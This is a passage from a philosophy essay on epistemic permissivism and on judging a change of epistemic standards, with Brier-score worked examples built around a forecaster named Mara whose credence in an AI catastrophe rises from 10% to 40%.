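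Ye replies that the threat of scepticism is exaggerated. People may treat their own standards as the best until they get a reason to think that a rival is equally good. We can go on using induction without first refuting counter-induction, because we have not learned that counter-induction is rational. If Ye is right, self-endorsement is unnecessary when our standards have no serious rival, and it cannot support them when they do.

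### What rationality is worth if both sets have it

Self-endorsement cannot settle the choice between standards, but perhaps rationality could. In *Immoderately rational*, Horowitz (2013) asks what is good about being rational, using the example of a birthday present for your brother. A company offers to adjust his brain so that he keeps all his current evidence and from now on believes what his evidence supports. This sounds like a good present if he often reasons badly.

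As Pettigrew explains it, she argues that the answer depends on how permissive rationality is. An extreme permissivist, who accepts any coherent credences, can say that rational people are the ones whose credences are immodest. A defender of uniqueness can say that being rational maximises expected accuracy from the point of view of the one rational credence. Moderate permissivists, who accept some coherent credences and reject others, face a difficulty. Suppose they count any credence from 0.6 to 0.8 as rational. By the Brier calculation, someone at 0.8 expects an irrational credence of 0.81 to be only 0.0001 less accurate than her own, and a rational credence of 0.7 to be 0.01 less accurate. If she cares about accuracy, she should prefer the irrational credence to the rational one.

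The problem is worse in Mara's case because the gap is wider. Suppose every credence from 10% to 40% is rational on her evidence. By her old standards, moving to an irrational 9% would lower her expected accuracy by 0.0001, and moving to a rational 40% would lower it by 0.09, or 900 times as much. If she still reasoned in the old way, knowing that 40% was rational would give her little reason to adopt it.

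Pettigrew offers several replies on behalf of moderate permissivists. If the rational credences are those from 0.6 to 0.8, everyone with a credence in that range expects 0.8 to do better than 0.81. Every irrational credence has a rational alternative that all rational people prefer to it, and no rational credence has this defect. But he acknowledges that this helps only if we already care what rational people expect, which is what Horowitz was asking about. He thinks her answer for uniqueness has the same weakness.

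He also suggests that rationality limits how inaccurate someone can be. For example, guaranteeing a Brier loss of no more than 0.36 requires a credence between 40% and 60%. Such a limit makes some sense for priors, but it can't apply to credences formed after seeing the evidence, because evidence should sometimes lower a credence to 1%.

In *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, Schoenfield (2019) tries to turn the question against defenders of uniqueness. She imagines a village where people call a credence "rotional" if it fits the ways of forming beliefs that they think promote accuracy. These ways must be describable without words like "rational", though the villagers need not be able to describe them. Such rules exclude a lot, including contradictions and counter-induction, but they don't determine whether someone's credence in rain in Honolulu should be 0.632 or 0.633, so more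 than one credence can be rotional.

A missionary arrives with pills that will give people the uniquely rational credences. The chief of the village asks why he should expect these to be more accurate than the rotional credences he would form without help. The missionary answers that a perfectly rational person has the rational credences and, since she measures accuracy with a strictly proper rule, expects them to be the most accurate. The chief points out that she expects her own credences to be the most accurate, whatever they are, so she expects this of the rational credences only if she is certain that hers are the rational ones.

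A rational person may well be uncertain whether her credence is the rational one. In Schoenfield's example, a reliable source tells someone that her credence is always within 0.1 of the rational one but matches it exactly only a third of the time. If her credence is 0.6, she should give some probability to 0.55 or 0.65 being the rational answer. The mathematics of immodesty doesn't show that whichever number is rational will also be the most accurate.

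Schoenfield assumes that what is rational for people depends only on their states of mind, and that they can rationally be uncertain about what is rational. She does not claim to have refuted uniqueness, and a defender can still hold, as a further principle, that we ought to expect rational credences to be accurate. In the later conversation, Horowitz and Dogramaci say that people who wonder what to think about a claim are asking how likely it is given their evidence, and this question seems to have only one answer. A weather forecaster who announced both a 40% and a 60% chance of showers would sound confused.

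That is a fair point about how we talk, but it doesn't help much in choosing between standards. Mara's old and new standards each give one estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and she has to decide which to accept. Schoenfield now thinks the dispute may be largely about how to use the word "rational". She compares it to asking whether there is more than one way to shoot an arrow well, where the answer may depend on whether one is writing a guide for archers or judging a competition.

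### Learning that the new set is rational

Suppose Mara is still at 10%, and someone whose judgment she trusts tells her that 40% would also be a rational credence on her evidence. If this news has no bearing on whether there will be a catastrophe, she should stay at 10%. She would still expect a Brier loss of 0.09 from her own credence and 0.18 from a credence of 40%.

The news could make a difference if it were evidence about the catastrophe. To make 40% look more accurate than 10%, it would have to raise her credence above the midpoint, 25%, which means multiplying her odds by more than 3. She should adopt 40% only if the news multiplied her odds by 6. By her old standards, it could have that effect only if people who reasoned in the new way had an excellent record on similar questions. She would then be changing her credence because of their record, and she could do that without knowing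 whether philosophers would call their standards rational.

Daniel Greco and Brian Hedden, and separately Ben Levinstein, have argued against permissivism using a principle that people should defer to rationality. Pettigrew replies in *What Is the Value of Rationality?* (2022) that the principle is false in the form their argument requires. If credences of 10% and 40% are both rational for Mara, it is hard to see how she could defer to both. If she followed a rule of adopting any credence she learned was rational, she would move from 10% to 40%, and then back again as soon as someone reminded her that 10% was rational too.

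It also matters what someone means by calling a rival credence rational. Schoenfield suggests that a person may call it rational if her ways of forming beliefs would have permitted it, setting aside the credence she has formed. Someone at 0.632 can then say that 0.633 is rational, but this gives her no reason to switch to it. Mara's old standards would not let her call 40% rational even in this sense, because they gave arguments from mechanism no weight and the rest of her evidence would not support that figure.

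If uniqueness is true, Mara would learn that 10% was irrational when she learned that 40% was *the* rational credence. She would then have a reason to move to 40%, provided she also accepted that rational credences are likely to be accurate, a premise Schoenfield thinks defenders of uniqueness still have to support. She would need to learn all this from a source she could trust by her old standards, since it would not be enough that her new standards favour themselves.

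Learning only that the new set is *also* rational has a smaller effect. On Ye's view, Mara is then no longer entitled to assume that her old standards are the best. That weakens her case for staying at 10%, but it gives her no reason to think that 40% is closer to the truth.

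## Judging the change by the old standards

Mara's change of mind was a mistake by her old standards. The case for accepting that judgment comes mostly from the debate about permissivism. Permissivists had to explain why a person shouldn't swap one rational belief for another whenever she likes, and many answered that she should judge the swap by the standards she has when she considers it.

### White's argument and the pill

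Suppose a juror has thought carefully about the evidence and believes that the defendant is guilty. She then learns that believing he is not guilty would be just as rational on the same evidence. She can't keep her belief because it is more rational. She could keep it because she is used to it, because it helps her sleep or because a coin came up heads, but none of those reasons has anything to do with whether he did it.

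Ye uses a case like this to set out White's 2005 argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who learns that the opposite belief is as rational as her own can keep her own only by choosing it arbitrarily.
2. It is irrational to hold a belief that one can choose only arbitrarily.
3. So once she has learned this, it is irrational for her to keep her belief.

In Ye's sense, choosing a belief arbitrarily means choosing it for a feature that doesn't matter epistemically, such as being familiar or popular. Features that do matter include being true, being justified and coming from a reliable method.

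The argument makes permissivism unstable without quite refuting it. The juror's belief can be rational only until she finds out that the opposite belief is rational too, and then she apparently has to suspend judgment. White thinks it odd that her belief could stop being rational because she learned a truth about what is rational in her situation. Permissivists would also lose a popular answer to disagreement, since she could no longer settle the matter by saying that she and the other jurors were all being rational.

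Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, contends that White's arguments fail. As Ye reports it, Meacham considers a simpler version, on which two beliefs can both be rational only if it is rational to pick between them arbitrarily. One can answer that two beliefs can both be rational even if some ways of arriving at them are not acceptable. A juror who tosses a coin may end up with a belief that the evidence permits, but she has still used a bad method. This answer doesn't work against Ye's version, because its first step is only that the juror has no way left to keep her belief except arbitrary choice, not that such a choice is acceptable.

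In White's best-known illustration, the juror has not yet looked at the evidence but knows that it permits either conclusion. She can examine it and believe whatever she then finds convincing. Or she can take one of two pills at random, one of which will make her believe that the defendant is guilty and the other that he is not. Examining the evidence is obviously the better way to get at the truth. But a permissivist seems unable to say why, because both methods are certain to give the juror a rational belief. Li (2018) points out in *The Demands of Epistemic Rationality* that if she did take a pill, it's unclear why she shouldn't take the other one afterwards.

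Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, applies the problem to betting. Someone has a credence of 0.6 in a claim but thinks that 0.2 would be equally rational. She can make a bet that pays back two dollars for every dollar staked if the claim is true. At 0.6 she should expect to gain 20 cents per dollar staked, and at 0.2 to lose 60 cents. Simpson finds it hard to see how she could decide whether to bet. The natural answer, that she should act on the credence she has because 0.2 is not her estimate of anything, requires her to have some reason to stay at 0.6, and White argues that she has none.

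### Why Schoenfield would refuse the pill

Schoenfield replies that the juror does have a reason, which comes from her standards. How the reply works depends on what the pill does.

If a pill changes the juror's belief but not her standards, she may end up with a belief that conflicts with those standards. Suppose she thinks that she reaches the true belief in 80% of cases like this one by following her standards. A pill chosen at random has only a 50% chance of giving her the true belief, whether or not the defendant is guilty. So she should examine the evidence instead of taking a pill, even though she doesn't yet know what she will conclude from it.

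A pill might instead change the juror's standards along with her belief. Her new standards would support whatever she then believed, so she would not be violating them. Schoenfield thinks she should still refuse, because she now cares about having a true belief and does not expect the new standards to be as good a guide to the truth as her current ones. If she chooses a pill at random, her chance of being right is still 50%, and the only difference is that she would feel better about the result.

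With a credence of 10%, Mara expects a Brier loss of 0.09 if she stays there and 0.18 if she moves to 40%, so she would expect a loss of 0.135 from a pill that gave her one or the other at random. These figures are the same whether or not the pill also changed her standards, because Brier loss measures only how far her credence is from the truth, regardless of whether it fits her standards.

The clearest argument for judging a change of standards by the old ones is that someone deciding whether to change has no others to use. She wants to know what would make her beliefs more accurate, and she can't work that out with standards she hasn't yet adopted. Her later approval of the new standards would not by itself be evidence that they are good.

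The argument applies to much more than pills. The expected loss of 0.18 would be the same if Mara had reached 40% by joining a cult, by hitting her head or by reading carefully for a year. Judged by any coherent standards, a replacement that would sometimes give a different answer has lower expected accuracy. If this argument were complete, careful reading would be no better by Mara's old standards than a blow to the head, as long as both took her to 40% on the same evidence. White's opponents wanted to explain why we should avoid an arbitrary switch, which is a change of belief or standards made without new evidence and for no reason that bears on truth. Schoenfield's reply explains that, but it also counts against changes that don't seem arbitrary.

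### What the old standards can say after the change

Schoenfield limits the authority of the old standards to the time before the change. She advises against taking the pill, but says that people who find out they have already taken it shouldn't worry. She has in mind people who realise that they are religious, or atheists, because of the community they grew up in. If the community gave them rational standards, and their beliefs fit those standards, she thinks they need not give up the beliefs when they learn where they came from.

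Schoenfield brings out an apparent conflict here with another of White's examples. A student has no opinion on a philosophical question. She knows that, from the same arguments, she will rationally come to answer yes if she studies at Oxford and no if she studies at Harvard. Then Oxford accepts her and Harvard turns her down. According to one version of the reflection principle, she should adopt now any opinion that she knows she will rationally hold later, provided she won't have lost information. On that principle, she should answer yes as soon as she opens Oxford's letter, which is absurd.

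Schoenfield restricts the principle so that the student should defer to her later self only if her later self has the same standards. The usual reason for deferring to one's later self is that she will know more, but a permissivist needs more than that to defer to anyone. An atheist may accept that the local priest is perfectly rational and knows the Bible far better than she does, and still not defer to him about whether Jesus performed miracles, because he weighs the evidence differently.

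Under the restricted principle, if Mara had known at the start of the year that the coming evidence would take her to 10% by her existing standards, she should have moved to 10% at once. If she had known only that she would end up at 40% because her standards were going to change, she should have ignored the forecast.

Now that Mara is at 40%, though, Schoenfield's view gives her no general reason to go back. But Schoenfield is less relaxed about opinions people acquire as adults, for example at graduate school. Standards formed early in life have usually shaped the rest of a person's outlook, so they tend to fit it. An adult's existing standards may already have had an answer to the question, and a new opinion may be irrational if it conflicts with them in ways she hasn't noticed. Mara was an adult, and her old standards did have an answer, so she ought to find out whether trusting arguments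 from mechanism about AI fits with how she reasons about everything else.

### Is the reply circular?

White and Richard Feldman both objected that appealing to standards leaves the problem unsolved, since we can still ask why the juror should have those standards. Ye therefore restates the argument in terms of standards. If someone learns that a rival set of standards is as rational as her own, she can keep her own only by choosing them arbitrarily. It is irrational to hold standards that one can choose only arbitrarily, so she can't rationally keep hers.

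Schoenfield would deny that the choice is arbitrary, because the person believes that her own standards are the better guide to truth. Ye's charge of circularity, mentioned above in connection with self-endorsement, concerns this belief. Suppose Mara is still at 10% and has just learned that her old standards and the new ones are equally rational. To defend the old ones in Schoenfield's way, she would have to reason like this:

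1. It is still rational for me to hold my old standards, now that I know about the new ones.
2. So it is still rational for me to believe that my old standards are the better guide to truth.
3. So I have a reason to prefer them that is not arbitrary.
4. So it is still rational for me to hold my old standards.

The conclusion is the same as the first premise. Mara can't drop the premise, because she is entitled to the belief in step 2 only as someone who rationally holds the old standards. If she held the new ones, she would believe the opposite. She also can't appeal to the rationality of holding the old standards yesterday. Ye grants that holding them was rational then, but the question is whether it still is after today's news.

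Ye distinguishes this from a milder kind of circularity, in which someone uses a rule to argue that the same rule is reliable. A person who trusts induction because it has worked so far is using induction, but "induction is reliable" is not one of her premises. Some philosophers find this milder kind acceptable. Mara's argument is worse because its conclusion is among its premises.

A defender of Schoenfield could answer that the four steps were meant to explain why a person who rationally holds the old standards will not feel that she might as well switch, and not to persuade anyone. The steps do seem to explain her state of mind, but they don't help someone who has to judge Mara's change and wants to know whether the old standards are the right ones to use.

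Schoenfield answers that defenders of uniqueness can't justify their standards independently either, so the circularity can't count against permissivists in particular.

Schoenfield notes one difference between the two sides in a footnote. Suppose a defender of uniqueness thinks that the only rational credence in the existence of pink elephants is 0.0023. She might argue that her other standards are rational, that the best explanation is that she reasons well, and that this standard is therefore probably rational too. A permissivist can argue in the same way that a standard is rational, but she can't always infer that it leads to the truth. On her view, no capacity explains why she has truth-conducive standards rather than some other rational set. Schoenfield calls having them "sheer luck". She doesn't regard this as an objection, since it is part of what permissivists believe.

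This is still uncomfortable for Mara to believe. If luck alone determines which of two rational sets of standards leads to the truth, she has to think that she was lucky before the year began or has been lucky since, and she can't point to anything about herself that makes one more likely than the other.

Ye has two replies, both described earlier. First, a person's other standards can support a local standard, so the rest of Mara's reasoning might support her rule about arguments from mechanism or count against it. Second, people are entitled to treat their own standards as the best until they have reason to think that a rival is as good. Ye takes this second strategy from Crispin Wright and Katia Vavova.

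The appeal to entitlement doesn't favour the old standards over the new, though it seems strong against Schoenfield. At the start of the year, Mara was entitled to judge by track records alone, provided nothing had suggested that other methods were as good. At the end of the year, she is entitled to her new standards on the same condition. She loses this entitlement once she takes the alternative seriously, and anyone wondering whether her change was rational has already begun to do that.

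### What makes the old standards binding

Li raises a related difficulty for permissivists like Schoenfield, who say that a person must reason by her own standards and may not use someone else's, however rational those are. If her standards are immodest, she will judge by them that they are the best guide to truth. But she reaches that judgment only if she follows them, so it can't explain why she has to follow them.

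Li illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately absurd theory on which there are two rational sets of standards, one for black-haired people and one for blonde people. Suppose a black-haired woman thinks the blonde standards are the better guide. On this theory, she is incoherent, but there is nothing incoherent about having black hair and admiring the blonde standards. A better theory has to explain what about her makes a set of standards hers, in a way that shows why she would be wrong to depart from it.

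Li objects to both of the earlier accounts of what a person's epistemic standards are. If they are the methods the person trusts, it is easy to see why she shouldn't depart from them, but few people have beliefs about epistemic standards. If they are her dispositions to form beliefs, they are too hard to violate. Someone with an unconscious bias may regularly form beliefs in a way that he would disown if he noticed it. We want to say that he is falling short of his standards, but on the dispositional account the bias is one of those standards.

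Li leaves aside whether a person can rationally change her standards, but the difficulty matters for that question too. The difficulty is less serious for Mara than for most people, because she had an explicit view about what counted as evidence and would have defended it if asked. If someone drifted between ways of thinking without ever having a view about method, it may be unclear what her old standards were, and even less clear why they should bind her.

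### Standards that suit one's own abilities

Simpson agrees with White's side that Schoenfield's reply is unsatisfactory, though he is a permissivist himself. He argues that the reply undermines her claim that the rival standards are rational. If Mara can judge the new standards only by her old ones, all she can say about them is that they lead to less accurate credences, in this case and in general, and that sounds like a criticism. Simpson thinks that people who hold defective standards are usually open to blame, and that no one can be to blame for doing what is permissible.

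He makes the same objection to David Enoch's suggestion that one credence might be the most rational and others rational enough. If what makes the first credence better is epistemically irrelevant, White's problem returns. If it is relevant, people with the other credences have failed to respond to something they should have.

The link between inaccuracy and blame looks like the weak point here. We don't normally blame people for everything they could have done better. A weather forecaster can think her colleague's method is slightly less accurate than her own without thinking he is irrational to use it. Simpson admits he has shown only that Schoenfield's position has drawbacks, not that it is untenable.

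His own proposal is that different standards can suit different people. He compares standards to software and cognitive abilities to hardware, and notes that how well a program runs depends on the machine. In his example, two detectives, Mars and Drew, have the same evidence about a crime that either X or Y committed. Mars is 70% confident that X did it, and Drew is 70% confident that Y did. Mars is very good at telling when a witness is insincere, so she weighs each statement separately. Drew is poor at that but good at judging what a large and varied body of evidence supports, so she considers the statements together. Each has worked alone for years and has usually gotten cases like this one right.

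Each detective's record shows that her own method is the more accurate one for her, so she has a reason to stick to it. She doesn't have to claim that it is better in itself, and she can agree that the other detective is reasoning well. Simpson adds that this makes a person's standards less of an accident from her own point of view. An ordinary Bayesian just happens to have her priors, whereas a detective uses the method that fits her abilities, which are part of who she is.

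Simpson accepts that the proposal has limits. If Mars learns that Drew's record is as good as her own, she may have to move towards Drew's opinion, perhaps to something near 50%, and then they no longer disagree. The proposal works best when each detective knows a lot about her own methods and little about the other's. It also justifies fewer disagreements than permissivists might like. A person needs some reason to think the disagreement comes from a difference in abilities and standards, and that her own standards are the most accurate for her to use. Simpson doesn't require her to be certain of either.

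Ye's two detectives, with their witness statements and car traces, are a variation on this example. Ye objects that the reason isn't available to everyone. A detective whose abilities were perfect in every respect would find no rational method better suited to her than another, so if she learned that two methods were both rational, she would have no reason to choose one over the other. Ordinary detectives could then avoid arbitrariness while a perfect one could not, but perfect abilities shouldn't put her at a disadvantage.

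Ye also doubts that people could have a good reason to prefer their own standards that doesn't depend on those standards. The reason can't be that their standards are more rational, since both sets are assumed to be rational, or that they are more likely to lead to the truth, since people with the rival standards would say the same about theirs. Little else seems relevant. And if people with the rival standards could see that ours were better in some important way, we might question how rational it was for them to keep theirs.

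Simpson's detective example counts somewhat against this, because people with different standards can both check a track record. If Mara discovered that her method usually gave the wrong answer, she would have a reason to give it up, whatever she had thought of it before. Ye's point about the perfect detective is better, but it matters mainly to someone who wants a defence of permissivism that covers every possible case. Mara is not a perfect reasoner, and she can use the kind of reason Simpson describes if she has one.

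The proposal affects a single person differently from the two detectives. Mara and Drew can both be right to keep their methods, because their abilities differ. Mara has only one set of abilities at any time, so for her the question is which standards suit her now. When the year began, she may have been unable to tell whether an argument from mechanism was good, in which case she was probably wise to ignore all such arguments, but a year's reading could have made her a better judge of them.

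To find out, she could test herself on arguments about settled questions in other fields, without looking up the answers first. Suppose she tries 40, and the predicted outcome occurred in 20 of them. She finds the argument convincing in 12 of those 20 cases and in 2 of the 20 where the outcome did not occur. She is then six times as likely to be convinced when the prediction is true as when it is false. If the same ratio held for arguments about AI, being convinced by one would raise her odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. It might not hold, because questions about a new technology could be harder than the ones she practised on. The ratio is also uncertain because it depends on only 2 cases in which she was convinced of a false prediction.

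If it did carry over, her old standards, which count track records as evidence, would also put her at or near 40%, and the conflict would largely disappear. If she has no such record, her feeling that she has become a good judge of these arguments rests on her new standards and carries no weight under her old ones. So Simpson's reason can show that the old standards support a change after all, but it gives us no grounds for overruling them when they do forbid the change.

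### Right for everyone, or only right for me?

In 2023, Dandelet posed a dilemma for anyone who answers White by appealing to standards. She uses "standards" in the narrower sense, for the weight a person gives to believing truths and to avoiding falsehoods. In her example from *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth and Jane have the same evidence about whether Mr Darcy has wronged Mr Wickham. Elizabeth is intellectually adventurous and believes he has. Jane cares more about avoiding error and suspends judgment.

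Dandelet first argues that Elizabeth can't merely have a taste for boldness. Suppose she has this taste but regards it as a fault, a rashness that leads her to believe too much. A pedlar offers her a pill that will make her more cautious and remove her belief about Darcy. She would have no reason to refuse it just because it would change her inclinations, since she would like to be rid of them. Her standards can give her a reason to refuse only if she values them, which means thinking that she has good reason to weigh truth and error as she does.

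Now we can ask whether she thinks that everyone has good reason to weigh them in that way, or only people like her.

If Elizabeth thinks everyone does, then she believes that Jane is making a mistake and, in effect, that there is one best response to the evidence, which is very close to uniqueness. Permissivists would have to say that everyone with standards of their own believes something like uniqueness and is wrong. They could have given a simpler explanation without mentioning standards, which is that people avoid arbitrary switches because they mistakenly believe that only one answer is rational. Dandelet considers the reply that "rational" is a relative term, so that Elizabeth and the permissivist aren't contradicting each other. Dandelet thinks this could be made to work, but it turns permissivism from a claim about what people ought to believe into a claim about what "rational" means.

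If Elizabeth thinks that only people like her have reason to weigh truth and error in her way, she owes an explanation of what about her gives her this reason. We can often give such explanations. One person has reason to spend the afternoon with another because they are friends, and a philosopher has reason to stay in philosophy because she has built her life around it. But there is no such explanation for the absurd view that only people with brown hair have reason to care about their friends, and it is hard to find one for Elizabeth's view. She could say that she would no longer be herself if she changed, which might be true if she lost her religion or all her political convictions, but is not plausible for a small change in how much evidence she wants before she believes gossip.

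The dilemma also applies to standards in the wide sense, though with less force. When Mara was at 10%, she expected that anyone with the same evidence would be less accurate at 40%. She therefore valued her standards as a guide for everyone, which raises the question of how she could have regarded people who used other standards as equally rational. Schoenfield answers that a person can think her own way of weighing evidence is the most accurate without thinking that people who weigh it differently break any rule of good reasoning. This position is coherent and falls slightly short of uniqueness. But it means Mara is kept from switching by her belief that one answer is better for everyone, and permissivism contributes nothing to that.

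Simpson can explain why a method might be right for one person and not for another. Mars, for example, should use her method because she can tell when witnesses are lying. The explanation is good where it applies, but it doesn't apply to two people with the same abilities who weigh the evidence differently.

### Caring about truth

Dandelet's own answer to White doesn't appeal to standards. She treats his argument as a request for an explanation rather than a refutation of permissivism, because we would need a much better account of what makes a reason epistemic to show that no reason against arbitrary switching could be a properly epistemic one. Her example is a woman who has considered the evidence about God and is agnostic. Pascal's wager has convinced the woman that believing would be in her interest, and that she could probably bring herself to believe by going to church and keeping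 the right company. Still, part of her resists, apparently out of concern for truth, and Dandelet asks what that concern consists in.

Permissivists who appeal to standards think of concern for truth as wanting certain results, namely true beliefs and few false ones. Dandelet thinks this leaves something out, which she explains by comparing concern for truth to love. Bernard Williams described a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If the man reflects that she is his wife, and that morality permits him to save her in situations like this, he has had "one thought too many". A loving husband goes to her without consulting morality first, and he is not sorry to be a person who does that. The two husbands may want exactly the same things for their wives, but the loving one gives certain considerations no weight when his wife is in danger.

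On Dandelet's account, someone who cares about truth is similar. While she is working out what to believe, she is moved by the evidence and not by the advantages of believing one thing or another, and she is glad of this. This explains why the agnostic isn't tempted by Pascal's advice, and why she would not take one of White's pills at random even if she knew that both beliefs were rational, since which pill she happens to pick up has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Dandelet suggests that it may also explain why we dislike wishful thinking. A wishful thinker may happen to believe what the evidence supports, but he has let something other than evidence influence him.

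The account has clear advantages over Schoenfield's. It doesn't require the juror to think that her own standards are the best, so it avoids Ye's charge of circularity and the question of whether she values them for everyone or only for herself. Permissivists of every kind can accept it. Ye, who thinks that an arbitrary choice between two equally rational beliefs is acceptable, might object that the account only describes how people who care about truth feel and doesn't show that they are right to feel that way. Dandelet could reply that approving of this insensitivity is part of caring about truth, just as it is part of loving someone, and that no further reason is needed. The strength of this reply depends on how good the comparison with love is, and Dandelet herself says that the idea needs more work.

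We can apply Dandelet's account to a change like Mara's by asking whether anything other than evidence moved her. During her year of reading she may have made friends who were worried about AI, or started looking for a job in the field, and the people around her would have welcomed a credence of 40% more than one of 10%. If she would have stayed at 10% given the same arguments but sceptical friends, then her change was at least partly of the kind that Dandelet's account rules out. Staying at 10% to please sceptical friends would have been just as bad.

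Suppose Mara passes the test. She changed because she thought about the arguments and came to believe that they bore on whether there would be a catastrophe. Dandelet's account allows this but doesn't endorse it, because it requires her to be moved by evidence without specifying what counts as evidence. Her concern for the truth led her to ignore arguments from mechanism a year ago, when she thought they had no bearing on it, and leads her to attend to them now that she thinks they do. The account rules out switching for the sake of some benefit or on the toss of a coin. But when someone changes her mind about what counts as evidence by reflecting on it, we still have to decide whether to judge the change by her old standards or her new ones.

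## When the old standards count against themselves

Someone's old standards can sometimes support changing them. Mara's old rule was that only track records count, and a track record can show that her way of forecasting works badly. She would then have a reason, by her old standards, to give up part of them.

Standards can count against themselves even if they are immodest, meaning that the person who holds them expects them to do better than their rivals, as anyone with coherent standards does. That expectation covers all of the person's standards together, including how they would respond to bad news. Suppose a nurse trusts her thermometer, and also thinks that a thermometer is broken if it disagrees with three others. She expects hers to agree with them. If it doesn't, she throws it away, still following her own standards.

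### Testing one part by the rest

Even if Mara doubts her forecasting method, she can still rely on arithmetic, her notes, and the rule that a method deserves less trust the more often it fails. Almost everyone has some version of that rule.

Ye calls standards self-undermining when their holders could see that a rival is better. Ye doubts whether such standards are rational, and this seems right about a person who has seen that the rival is better and keeps using the old standards anyway. But the nurse was reasonable to trust her thermometer until she compared it with the others.

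If Mara gives up her method in this way, her standards as a whole may not have changed, because they already included how to treat the method after a bad record. She should recalculate her old answer of 10% with the failures included. The more of the rise this explains, the weaker the claim that the change is wrong by her old standards.

### Eight events out of twenty

Here is a variation on Mara's case. Before her year of reading, she used track records to forecast 20 developments in AI. She gave each a credence of 10% and wrote the forecasts down. She expected about two of the developments to happen, and eight did.

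If the events were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability that exactly k of them would happen is

C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from 20. For k = 8 this is about 0.00036. Adding the probabilities of 9, 10 and so on up to 20 gives about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,400.

Unlikely things happen to good forecasters too, so a low probability doesn't by itself show that Mara's method is bad. She also needs to know how likely the result would be if the method were bad. If events of this kind happen 40% of the time, the probability of exactly eight is 0.18, about 505 times as high as under her method. Suppose she had always given a 1% chance to a true rate of 40% and a 99% chance to a rate of 10%. Her odds on 40% then rise from 1:99 to 505:99, a probability of about 84%, and her credence in the next event of the same kind should be about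 35%. She reaches that figure by her old standards, without giving any weight to arguments from mechanism.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the 20 events came in groups, and the events in each group could only happen together. A single breakthrough might make four of them happen at once. Mara would then have far fewer than 20 separate tests:

| Grouping | Result | Chance of a result at least this high if the rate is 10% | How strongly the result favours 40% over 10% | Credence in 40%, starting from 1% |
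|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate events | 8 of 20 | 0.0004 | 505 times | 83.6% |
| 10 pairs | 4 of 10 | 0.013 | 22 times | 18.5% |
| 5 groups of four | 2 of 5 | 0.081 | 4.7 times | 4.6% |

With five groups, a result like this would happen about one time in 12 even if every 10% forecast was right. Mara should still think her method is probably fine.

Real events are seldom so closely linked, but a looser link can have a similar effect. Suppose that in nine periods out of ten progress is slow and each event has a 5% chance, and that in the remaining period there is a boom and each has a 55% chance. The average is 10%, so Mara's forecasts were correct given what she knew. Yet eight or more of the events will happen about 9% of the time, almost always because there is a boom. She should conclude from the eight events that she is probably in a boom. She should raise her forecasts while it lasts,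 but she has no reason to give up her method.

To tell a bad method from a boom, she can look at why the eight events happened. She has learned a lot about her method if they have nothing in common, but little if one new technique lies behind six of them. She should decide how closely the events are connected before she sees the results, because afterwards she could easily use a connection to excuse bad forecasts. She should also check how she chose the 20 forecasts. If she made 200 forecasts at 10%, about 20 of those events should have happened even if her method is good, so selecting the ones that surprised her would prove nothing.

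These events also differ from the question Mara cares about, and a method can be poor at forecasting progress in AI but good at forecasting disasters. The existing record doesn't show how far the failure extends, and nobody has a record of 20 global catastrophes to check the method against, so she has to use her own judgment.

### Failure does not choose a successor

Suppose the eight events were independent and Mara's method has failed. She has reason to leave it, but several other methods would have done better. She could keep using track records but treat her 10% forecasts in this field as if they were 40%. She could rely on the record of AI alone and ignore older technologies. Or she could start listening to arguments from mechanism.

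Her original forecasts had an average Brier loss of 0.33, from eight losses of 0.81 and twelve of 0.01. If she had simply said 40% every time, the average would have been 0.24. This crude correction might even raise her credence in a catastrophe from 10% to 40%, if she counted a catastrophe as an event of the same kind. Her credence would then match the one reached under the new standards, but she would still give arguments from mechanism no weight, so the two would differ again as soon as somebody produced another such argument.

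To earn Mara's trust by her old standards, arguments from mechanism would have to do better than the crude correction. Suppose someone had used these arguments to forecast the same events in advance, giving ten events a 70% chance and the other ten a 10% chance. Seven of the first ten happened, and so did one of the other ten. The average loss would then be 0.15, because the forecasts separate the events that were likely from the ones that weren't. Mara's old standards would directly support the new ones if arguments from mechanism had a record like that. The failure of her old method alone is not evidence for the new standards.

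Ye imagines an oracle who tells someone that the process behind her belief is unreliable, but that no other process, including suspending judgment, is better. It seems she can rationally keep her belief, since changing it would not bring her closer to the truth. On this view, evidence that a method is unreliable counts against using it only if there is also evidence that something else is more reliable. Mara does have a better alternative, though so far it is only the crude correction.

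### MacIntyre on crises

Alasdair MacIntyre's 1977 essay *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science* describes failures more serious than a few wrong predictions. In one example, a man believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly, until they suddenly fire him. In another, a man's supposed friends vote to keep him out of their club. Each man loses more than one belief, because he no longer knows how to read people's smiles and compliments.

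MacIntyre's main example is Hamlet, who returns to the Danish court and can no longer tell what is going on there. MacIntyre thinks that someone in this position has to construct a new narrative that explains both how he could intelligibly have held his old beliefs and how they could have misled him so badly. The man who lost his job might come to see that his colleagues were polite to everyone, and that he had mistaken politeness for respect. This explains why his old view fitted the evidence for so long and why he didn't see the dismissal coming.

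David Corfield notes in *More about MacIntyre* (2006) that the essay compares a community of inquirers to a person in such a crisis. A tradition of inquiry can fail by standards that its own members accept. A rival deserves their allegiance if it can explain both why the tradition failed and why it had worked as well as it did. MacIntyre uses this to argue that science can progress through a succession of narratives, each accounting for the phenomena better than the last.

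In Mara's case, the explanation might be that track records are a good guide as long as the processes behind them stay the same, which is why they served her well for older technologies. They fail when the processes change, and looking at how a system works often shows that a change is coming. This explanation meets both of MacIntyre's demands, but the crude correction doesn't, because it gives no reason why 10% should have meant 40%.

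But it is easy to invent explanations of one's past errors. The man who joined a cult will say that he used to trust his family because they had deceived him, and that he now sees through them. Unlike Mara's, his old standards had not failed by any test he accepted before he joined, so there was no failure for the new ones to explain. His explanation also predicts nothing that his family could check, whereas Mara's implies that track records should do worse in fields where the processes have recently changed. MacIntyre's second demand is worth little unless the failure was real by the old standards and the explanation can be tested.

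### Kuhn on arguing in a circle

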